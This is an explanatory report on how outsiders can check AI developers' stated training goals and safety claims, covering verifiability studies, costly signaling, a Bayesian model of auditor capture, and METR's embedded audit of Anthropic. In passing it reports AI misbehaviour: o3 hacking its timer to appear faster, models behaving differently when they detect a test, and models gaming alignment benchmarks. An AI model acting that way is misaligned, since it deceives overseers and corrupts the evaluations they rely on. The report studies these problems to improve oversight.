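# Verifying an AI developer's stated intentions when the public suspects bad faith

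## What developers claim and what would convince a doubter

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about what they are trying to make. Anthropic has a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should answer requests and when they should refuse. Developers also publish safety reports and lists of forbidden uses, promise to test models before release, and occasionally announce that a model is too dangerous to release.

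Training goals, deployment limits and pledges are all stated intentions, meaning what a developer says publicly about the goals it trains a model toward or the limits it will keep to. A training goal is the behavior or values a developer says its training should produce. A deployment limit governs who may use a model, for what purposes, or whether the developer releases it at all. A pledge is a promise about future conduct.

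Outsiders can rarely tell whether such statements are true. Companies train their models internally, on data that few others see, and most people can use the finished model only through the company's servers. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, point out that a race between developers may tempt them to overstate how responsibly they work, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. Companies usually defend the limits on access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Some of these defenses are good, but outsiders cannot tell which, and surveys show that much of the public starts from distrust. A method of checking that satisfies a specialist can therefore do almost nothing to convince a person who expects lies.

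### How a model gets its goals

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts little by little. A developer therefore does not write goals into it the way a programmer writes a rule into a spreadsheet. In the long first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After this stage, it can continue a physics lecture or a ransom note about equally well.

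The developer then narrows the range of answers the model gives. Staff write examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). People also compare answers, and further training adjusts the weights to favor the kind they preferred (reinforcement learning from human feedback). OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, lists both methods. The developer can also use a written constitution or specification at this stage. People or another model grade answers by how well they fit the document, and the developer uses the grades to train the model.

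Newer "reasoning" models go through a further stage of training on difficult tasks with graded results. According to an explainer from ARI, a US advocacy group, the model may find shortcuts that look like success if the goals or the grading are flawed. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, hacked its timer, so it appeared faster than it was.

A developer's published document, the training it carried out and the resulting model can disagree without anyone having lied. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed et al. (2026) measured part of this disagreement using more than 100 statements about desired behavior from developers' own specifications. They generated prompts to bring out each behavior in 16 models from six developers and had other models judge the answers. They found consistency gaps of up to 20%, even when each developer's own model was the judge. Such a gap shows that a model departs from its document,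 but it does not show bad faith, because training is imprecise enough that a sincere developer would produce some gap too. Following the document on every prompt would not show good faith either, because the developer could have trained the model toward something else that the prompts never brought out.

### Claims about the past, the present, the future and motive

On the page, stated intentions all look much alike. They differ a great deal in what evidence for them could exist.

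Someone with the training data, the code and the logs of the run could, in principle, check a developer's claim about how it trained a model, but outsiders get only a summary. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, judged that this leaves the exact methods of acquiring data unclear. Legal duties to disclose do not automatically help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that many proposals call for disclosures that would not serve the proposals' own goals, and that there is a further gap between what the rules require and what is enforced. Negative claims, such as "We did not train the model to favor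 our own products", are the hardest to check, because the checker needs to know that the record is complete and that nothing in it contradicts the claim.

Claims about the present concern which model is running and under which safeguards. They are harder to check than they should be, because anyone with an account can question the product, but its name may refer to more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its complexity and what the user asked for. Smaller versions took over once a user hit a usage limit, and OpenAI kept retraining the router as people used it. A tester who reported on "GPT-5" was therefore reporting on the mixture in use that day, and wouldn't automatically know whether the public got the same one. In *Finding Ways to Credibly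 Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests paying informers to expose false claims, such as those of a lab that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors.

A pledge is different because there is no fact to check when a developer makes it. Outsiders can look at whether the developer kept its earlier pledges and what it would lose by breaking this one, but this gives them only evidence about the pledge, not verification. Brundage offers a partial solution. Under his standard, a trustworthy developer makes complete and accurate statements about risks and uses, and has no current plan to use its capabilities to harm others. Any change of plan must also show early enough for other people to act. Nobody can check what a developer will do in the future, but this last requirement makes it enough to check whether the developer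 is visible enough now for others to notice a change in time.

Doubters also question a developer's motives. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic's reason was that the model's cybersecurity abilities made broad release irresponsible. It gave selected technology partners access instead, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, treated the same announcement as salesmanship in Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Brokenomics*. He wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had spent years selling models by "scaremongering", and that this one was "too powerful to release" only until June 2. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* calls Anthropic's actions "quite understandable"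 and says the company is unusual in how it justifies them.

No inspection could settle a dispute about a developer's motives. An internal memo would show what one person wrote on one day, and a company contains many people with mixed reasons. Observers can only infer motive from conduct. Unfortunately, doubters seem to care most about claims of motive.

### Most published claims fail before anyone tests them

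Discussion of how to check AI developers' statements effectively starts with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a long report that Brundage and dozens of co-authors wrote after an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco. By then many technology companies had adopted ethics principles, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Instead of more argument about principles, the report proposes asking for verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. It notes that people board airplanes because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind airline safety, and that manufacturers' publicity has little to do with it. Its ten recommendations cover institutions (outside audits, bounties for finding flaws), software (audit trails, tools for interpreting models) and hardware (secure chips, exact measurement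 of computing power).

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also gives examples of what developers typically promise, from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a general assurance of acting in line with society's interests. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its data protocols, but it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against the general assurance. The report describes a lasting tension that better drafting will not remove, because narrow properties are easier to verify but society wants to know about the broad ones. It also warns that a verifiable claim may go unverified because nobody demands the check, and that exposing a false claim may change nothing if the people it harmed lack power.

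In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Archie Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate developers' claims using only what the developers released alongside them. He collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and scored each on a six-field rubric for whether an outsider could reproduce it. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. Most of the rest had ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test behind them, or a test setting that outsiders could not access.

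These faults call for different remedies. Suppose a developer writes that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests. A reader needs to know which requests the developer tested, how many times it tried each one, and what it counted as a refusal. A developer who wanted scrutiny could write the few paragraphs this takes in an afternoon. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, reduces the reader's task to asking what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and why that test supports the claim. Careful writing can't make up for missing access, because an outsider can't rerun a test on a model or dataset that only the developer holds.

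Chaudhury presents the audit, which used a small sample and his own rubric, as a proof of concept. His 21% figure measures documentation, so the other 79% of claims are not necessarily false. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* also found many claims poorly supported. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies used different documents and scales, so their overall figures differ and should not be averaged. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts safety claims into five types, sets out what an outsider would need to evaluate each, and concludes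 that failures are concentrated where the consequences of a claim are highest.

That fits the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify. It also explains a change in Brundage's emphasis. If published material is not enough to verify a claim, outsiders need to see what is unpublished, and his more recent *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks for outside bodies to verify developers' claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

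### Cheap talk and costly signals

A developer can also try to be believed without opening its records, by doing something a liar would not do. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and a dishonest speaker could make it just as easily. "We take safety seriously" is cheap talk. Sincere and insincere developers both say it, so hearing it gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

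The alternative is a costly signal. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, an analysis of how states signal their intentions to one another, Yoder (2026) explains that such a signal must hurt a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. An observer learns very little from an act that would hurt both equally. The test for an AI developer is therefore whether a company that did not mean what it said would have done the same thing, rather than how much the company gave up, which is what people usually ask.

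The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought this theory to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023. One of its authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. (*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had applied signaling to AI companies some months earlier, complaining that most advice to them ignored their actual incentives.) CSET describes four mechanisms:

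- Tying hands means making a public promise that an audience will punish the sender for breaking, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs are paid at the outset, for example by building facilities for testing and evaluation.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with a verification scheme that the sender must keep running.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time. Investment in more interpretable models is CSET's example.

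CSET then compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed system card with GPT-4, which researchers liked. CSET judged it a weak signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors and overshadowed it. Anthropic had delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company released a product of similar ability, giving up possible revenue. CSET counted the delay as an installment cost that made Anthropic's safety promises more credible.

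Delaying a release costs a developer money. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, explains that developers recoup much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. But how strongly a delay suggests sincerity depends on its net cost to a developer who is only pretending. If holding a model back also brings publicity and eager corporate customers, which is roughly Zitron's reading of Mythos, a pretender might do it gladly. Yoder identifies the same difficulty between states, where the receiver of a friendly gesture often cannot tell which of the sender's interests prompted it. A delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity, and stronger evidence when it is long and competitors are visibly taking the business.

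Tying hands looks more attractive because it penalizes only developers who break their word, but somebody has to impose the penalty. The law has begun to help. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that US state laws now require a growing number of AI disclosures, which anyone may compare with what the company tells investors, customers and the public. Discrepancies may lead to litigation, so a developer takes more risk in making a claim that its disclosures contradict.

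Even a well-made signal has two weaknesses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyzes them for a United States that wants to assure rivals it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Both weaknesses also apply to companies, with little change.

One problem is that power shifts. Penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a party that has since become far stronger, so a patient liar can behave well, wait, and then renege. Yoder similarly argues that rising states benefit from cooperating while they are weak, whatever they intend, so their cooperation is poor evidence of what they will do later. A young AI company that depends on the goodwill of regulators and customers is in much the same position.

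The other weakness is the type shift problem. Signaling theory usually assumes that the sender's intentions stay fixed, but they change as people change their minds and organizations replace staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) gives an example. Toner welcomed a pause by OpenAI that summer as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling safety concerns. Yet OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left. The pause could reveal only the intentions of the people who were there to decide on it.

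### A small model of persuasion

Talk, signals and checks can all go into one piece of arithmetic. Suppose an outside body examines a developer's claim, and the developer either passes or fails. A person who hears of a pass should update by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds of honesty = prior odds × P(pass if honest) / P(pass if dishonest)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% belief in the developer's honesty means odds of 0.25. Only the fraction on the right can change those odds. For cheap talk it equals 1, because honest and dishonest developers pass equally often, so belief doesn't change. A costly signal works by making dishonest developers unlikely to pass, which makes the denominator small.

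With a check, a dishonest developer can get through in two ways. The checker may be captured, meaning that it has come to serve the party it checks, through money, friendship or dependence, and in that case it passes the developer regardless. Or the checker may be honest and miss the lie. Write *c* for the chance of capture, as the listener sees it, and *d* for the detection rate, the probability that an honest checker exposes a false claim. Then:

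P(pass if dishonest) = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

For example, a listener might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a developer is honest. An honest developer passes the check 95% of the time, and the check detects a dishonest one 80% of the time if the checker has not been captured. If the listener puts the chance of capture at 10%, a dishonest developer has a 28% chance of passing (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). An honest developer is then about 3.4 times as likely to pass (0.95 / 0.28), so a pass raises the listener's belief in the developer's honesty from 20% to about 46%. If the listener puts the chance of capture at 60%, a dishonest developer has a 68% chance of passing, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and a pass raises belief only to about 26%.

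The obvious response is to build a better test. For the suspicious listener that hardly helps:

| Belief before the check | Believed chance of capture | Belief after a pass, detection rate 80% | Belief after a pass, perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 26% | 28% |
| 50% | 10% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 58% | 61% |

Even a check that detects every lie raises the suspicious listener's confidence only from 20% to about 28%, because the fraction cannot exceed 0.95 / *c*. For a check with an 80% detection rate to raise a listener's confidence from 20% to 50%, the listener would have to believe that the chance of capture is below 5%.

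These numbers are illustrative and don't measure any real audit or population, so anyone who thinks the inputs are wrong can try others. The structure of the calculation explains how the same check can satisfy a regulator and leave a doubter unconvinced. A regulator may have approved the checker, read its contract and met its staff, and so has grounds for a low *c*. A member of the public who reads that "independent experts" have cleared a company has no such grounds. Both can be reasoning correctly from what they know. They disagree about the checker, so explaining the test in more detail would not resolve the disagreement.

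The model assumes that a developer is either honest or dishonest, but a developer may be truthful about its safeguards and misleading about its motives. Also, *d* has to be the detection rate for the particular lie that the listener suspects. A flawless check of data-handling rules has a detection rate of about zero for a hidden training goal, so a pass gives someone worried about hidden goals no reason to change their mind. This is the tension between narrow and broad claims that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes.

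A reported failure persuades doubters much more easily than a reported pass, because a captured checker never reports a failure. With *c* at 60% and *d* at 80%, a reported failure lowers a suspicious listener's belief in the developer's honesty from 20% to below 4%.

Repeating the check helps if the checkers are independent, but belief rises slowly. The suspicious listener's belief reaches 33% after two passes and takes five to exceed 50%. If the same party pays both checkers, so that capturing one means capturing the other, a second pass raises belief only from about 26% to 27%.

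## Audits with inside access

A third-party audit gives an outside body information the public lacks, which should raise the detection rate *d* in the formula above. The practice is new and has few settled rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes developers granting access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and notes that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

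### From scope to expiry

Suppose a developer states that it did not train its model to favor its own products, and lets an auditor in to check.

The auditor and the company first agree on which claims the auditor will check and in which parts of the company. An auditor who may examine only the model on sale will learn nothing about a different version that staff use internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that audits cover the whole organization, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, leaves more to the company. Its report on third-party assessments allows developers to bring in outsiders to confirm the company's own tests, to test the model by different methods, or simply to supply expertise and staff. Supplying staff is useful to a developer but doesn't verify any claims, so a doubter who reads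 that outside experts "took part" should ask what they did.

Different kinds of access let an auditor check different things. An auditor with the weights can run the model without the public version's filters. Training records (the data, the instructions to graders, the logs) could show whether answers that praised the developer's products earned higher scores. Staff interviews help the auditor learn which records exist and what to ask for. Compute allocation records, which list which jobs used the company's chips and for how long, help show whether the training records are complete.

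Compute accounts have to be very exact to reveal a short extra training run. A hypothetical developer that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. An extra training run on 1,000 chips for ten days uses 240,000, or about 0.1% of the total. An auditor who reconciled the accounts to within 1% could miss that run, which may be enough to change how a finished model talks about a product.

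When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are probably the best protection against lying, because staff usually wrote them for some other purpose, but the company still chooses which ones to share. For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that an AI system summarize it for them. Using an AI system would need some care, since doubters will want to know who controls it.

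The auditor then tests the claim. Rerunning the developer's own tests can expose mistakes, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that this may require a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, and that models don't give the same answer every time. The auditor can also review the developer's documents and reasoning, though the Forum concedes that documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they operate. If the auditor designs new tests, the developer will find them harder to prepare for, although some models behave differently when they detect a test.

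Careful reading can still achieve a lot. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which argue that its models pose a particular level of danger, and in May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

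The developer usually sees the draft before publication. This is reasonable because auditors make mistakes and drafts contain secrets, but a right to comment is very different from a right to remove passages or veto the report. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* received a near-final draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval. After the May review, METR published both its original text and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. This is an easy and effective safeguard because it lets readers see what the exchange with the company changed.

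The public generally gets less than the auditor wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. METR attaches a statement about redactions to its reports, but the statement doesn't cover every omission. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR didn't flag the omission of some details that supported its key claims, because it judged them not relevant enough to its conclusions about risk. METR also offered companies a "silent exit" option. If companies can leave an audit quietly, readers can't tell how many audits went unpublished.

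Finally, audit findings can go out of date quickly. A developer can retrain a model the day after an auditor leaves, so *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding may mislead within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

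### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can mean many different things, so *Frontier AI Auditing* defines AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The auditor has to trust that the company's documents are genuine and that it has left out nothing important. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no one was auditing above AAL-1, and the paper recommends that level as the baseline for advanced AI in general.

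AAL-2 requires auditors to examine the company as a whole, use more non-public information, and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor can check a manager's statements against the company's records, but still has to assume that the records are broadly honest. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon.

At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor can also rule out "materially significant deception", meaning deception serious enough to matter to the audit's conclusions. Neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet, and the paper recommends that companies and funders pay for research and early pilots.

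An auditor could have months of access at a lower level and still be unable to rule out a lie. A diligent auditor will find contradictions in a careless company's records, but a company that sets out to deceive will try to make its records agree. To rule out deception, the auditor has to establish that no hidden model, training run or file exists, and the auditor can't tell from the company's records whether they are complete. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the company could not have shaped, for example from the chips themselves.

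This makes it hard to persuade a suspicious public, whose main worry is deliberate deception, because nobody can yet perform the audit that would address that worry. In the formula, *d* may be high at AAL-2 for exaggeration and sloppiness but much lower for an organized lie. Lower-level audits still make lying harder, because more employees have to join in, any of whom might talk, and the false records have to survive more questions.

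### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A slowdown among competitors only works if each can tell that the others are keeping to it. To make that possible, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. They are better suited to checking a promise about pace than occasional visitors, who see the company on one day and would have to reconstruct from records how fast it had been moving.

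On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Evaluators need expertise, including in how tests can go wrong, and independence, which Anthropic defines as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators and was in early talks with several more organizations.

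The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, on company hardware and in company workspace. Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic gave up its veto over the two reports that METR published in November, but kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could therefore always publish its conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the non-public evidence for them readers could see.

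### What METR found

METR's first publication after the announcement was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked under an older agreement, did not use the new access, and called their review "relatively lightweight". On November 5 METR published two documents from a much deeper engagement. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the same August report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development.

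| METR publication | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal version of the August Risk Report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Automated R&D review, November 5 | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive other internal data | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes every removal that was important to its conclusions |
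| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals Anthropic did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

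Anthropic could have vetoed the report but did not. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but none in the conclusions. Skeptics should give the company some credit for that, though not too much, because the public may never hear of vetoed reports.

In its November review of the automated R&D section, METR also agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had posed a low catastrophic risk. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. The review came out 16 weeks after July 15, a long time for a company whose pace of change was in question.

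Inside access made its clearest difference on the question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic had written that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

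The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, so it was hardly a lie. But Anthropic left out its own doubt about whether it had passed the figure it told readers it had not reached. No outsider could have discovered that doubt from the published report.

The acceleration assessment took more work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, or roughly half a person-year. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. The lack of payment does not settle whether METR was independent.

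Anthropic gave METR metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa writes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to run the unreleased models. An embedded evaluator who doesn't run the models has to trust the company's scores.

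The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR found that the score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

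Interviews and internal surveys supplied some of the missing information. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them personally about twelve times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which was sensible because a person can set up experiments much faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

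Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

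Little of this hedging reached readers. In its summary of the story, AP (2026) described the company as developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year before.

### Reading a report with most of the evidence removed

METR warned at the top of its acceleration assessment that, although it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR reported this reason without endorsing it and, according to Brinsa, acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

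Readers can still learn from such a report, but they have to assess each conclusion separately. The report supports its claim that scores rose faster after October 2025 with numbers, a method and several alternative analyses, so a statistician could challenge it. Even this claim depends on Anthropic's private data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but outsiders cannot reproduce those scores.

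METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, which may be the most alarming finding in the report. This finding is much harder to assess, because readers have little more than METR's word for it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and already expected fast progress, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, and he may be right. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. Outsiders lose more when ambiguous evidence is redacted, because its interpretation depends more on the evaluator's judgment, which they would want to check. The October review is another reason not to assume that hidden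 material favors the published conclusion, because the examples withheld there counted against Anthropic.

A reader can also ask whether a finding suits the company. An evaluator under the company's influence would be unlikely to volunteer that the public Risk Report had understated the company's own uncertainty, so that finding is more credible than a clean pass would be. The "twice as fast" finding is harder to classify. It is bad news for anyone who fears a loss of control, and it contradicts the impression Anthropic's August report gave. But it also supports Amodei's case for a slowdown and makes the company look good to investors. Someone who saw the Mythos announcement as salesmanship could easily see this finding the same way.

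In terms of the small model, METR's access probably raised the detection rate substantially, but the redactions gave readers no new reason to think METR less likely to be captured. The report could be strong evidence for a regulator who knows METR's staff and methods. Someone who thinks METR may be captured gains mainly the unflattering details and the parts of the analysis that METR could publish.

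### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Six weeks before METR's November reports, one of its own staff, Cotra (2026), argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She points out that companies' claims are vague and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. She thinks the field most needs a large amount of concrete new evidence, which outside investigators should help produce and publish as fully as they can.

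Cotra gives several reasons for publication. AI companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry can join the argument only if they have something to examine, and they stand to gain less from faster AI development than company employees do. Publication also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator gives only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

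This last argument matters most when the public suspects bad faith. A reader who is given a verdict has to trust both the evaluator's honesty and its judgment. Publishing the evidence reduces the need to trust the evaluator's judgment, since a hostile expert can look at the same data and disagree, but it does not remove the need to trust its honesty. Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust that evaluators are not "outright lying", so her proposal would do more for a skeptical scientist than for someone who suspects fabrication. Someone who suspects fabrication might still benefit if a scientist they already trust could examine the evidence.

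Developers reply that publishing some evidence would do harm. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute or training, is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them. After the November assessment, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling models responsibly, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

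Cotra accepts redactions that protect intellectual property, and admits that METR withheld its prompts and code from a report she worked on about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. But she wants competitors to learn from one another's evidence, and Anthropic's stated reason for redacting was to prevent that.

Whether withholding evidence is justified depends largely on the kind of evidence. If one company finds a better way to monitor its models, everyone is safer when its rivals copy it, unless attackers could also use the details to evade the monitor. But publishing a method for speeding up AI research would work against a slowdown. Anthropic's argument for withholding evidence is therefore strongest for the acceleration assessment, and would be much weaker for examples of failed monitoring that contained no usable attack.

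A reader cannot check what kind of evidence a redaction hides. A company would often remove the same passage whether it was protecting its commercial interests or public safety, and its stated reason would sound the same either way. As a partial remedy, a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, could read the unredacted report and confirm that each removal fits the stated reason. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would have a second evaluator's account of what was removed.

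### Risk is not the same as training goals

None of these reviews set out to establish whether Anthropic trains Claude toward the values in its published constitution. The October review came closest, because misalignment concerns the goals a model ends up with. But it assessed whether those goals might cause a catastrophe, not whether the company had told the truth about its aims. A developer could train a model to promote its products or political views and still pose very little catastrophic risk, while one that sincerely pursued every value in its constitution could produce something dangerous by accident.

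METR's reasons for agreeing matter too. If the risk is low mainly because a model can't do much damage, METR would reach the same conclusion whatever goals the company had trained into it.

The November engagement looked more deeply into training, but to answer a different question. The data Anthropic offered METR, at least in the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, covered how much training the company did and how well it worked. To check a training goal, an auditor would need to see the instructions given to graders, the examples of preferred answers and the scores that particular answers earned, and would need some assurance that no other training followed. Employee-like access might well include these records. But Anthropic lists training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish, so even after a successful check, the public might see only the auditor's conclusion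 and not the evidence for it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has a similar gap. It proposes that auditors cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Unintended behavior clearly includes a model pursuing the wrong goal by accident, but a goal that the developer chose and concealed fits poorly there because it was intended. An auditor might still find such a goal by checking the company's claims, provided the company had made a claim precise enough to be false and had agreed to include it in the audit.

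## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Whether an auditor reports an embarrassing finding depends partly on who chose the auditor, who pays, and who can end the contract. When auditors lose their independence, the cause is usually an ordinary arrangement that nobody involved would call corrupt, and rarely a bribe.

### Routes to capture

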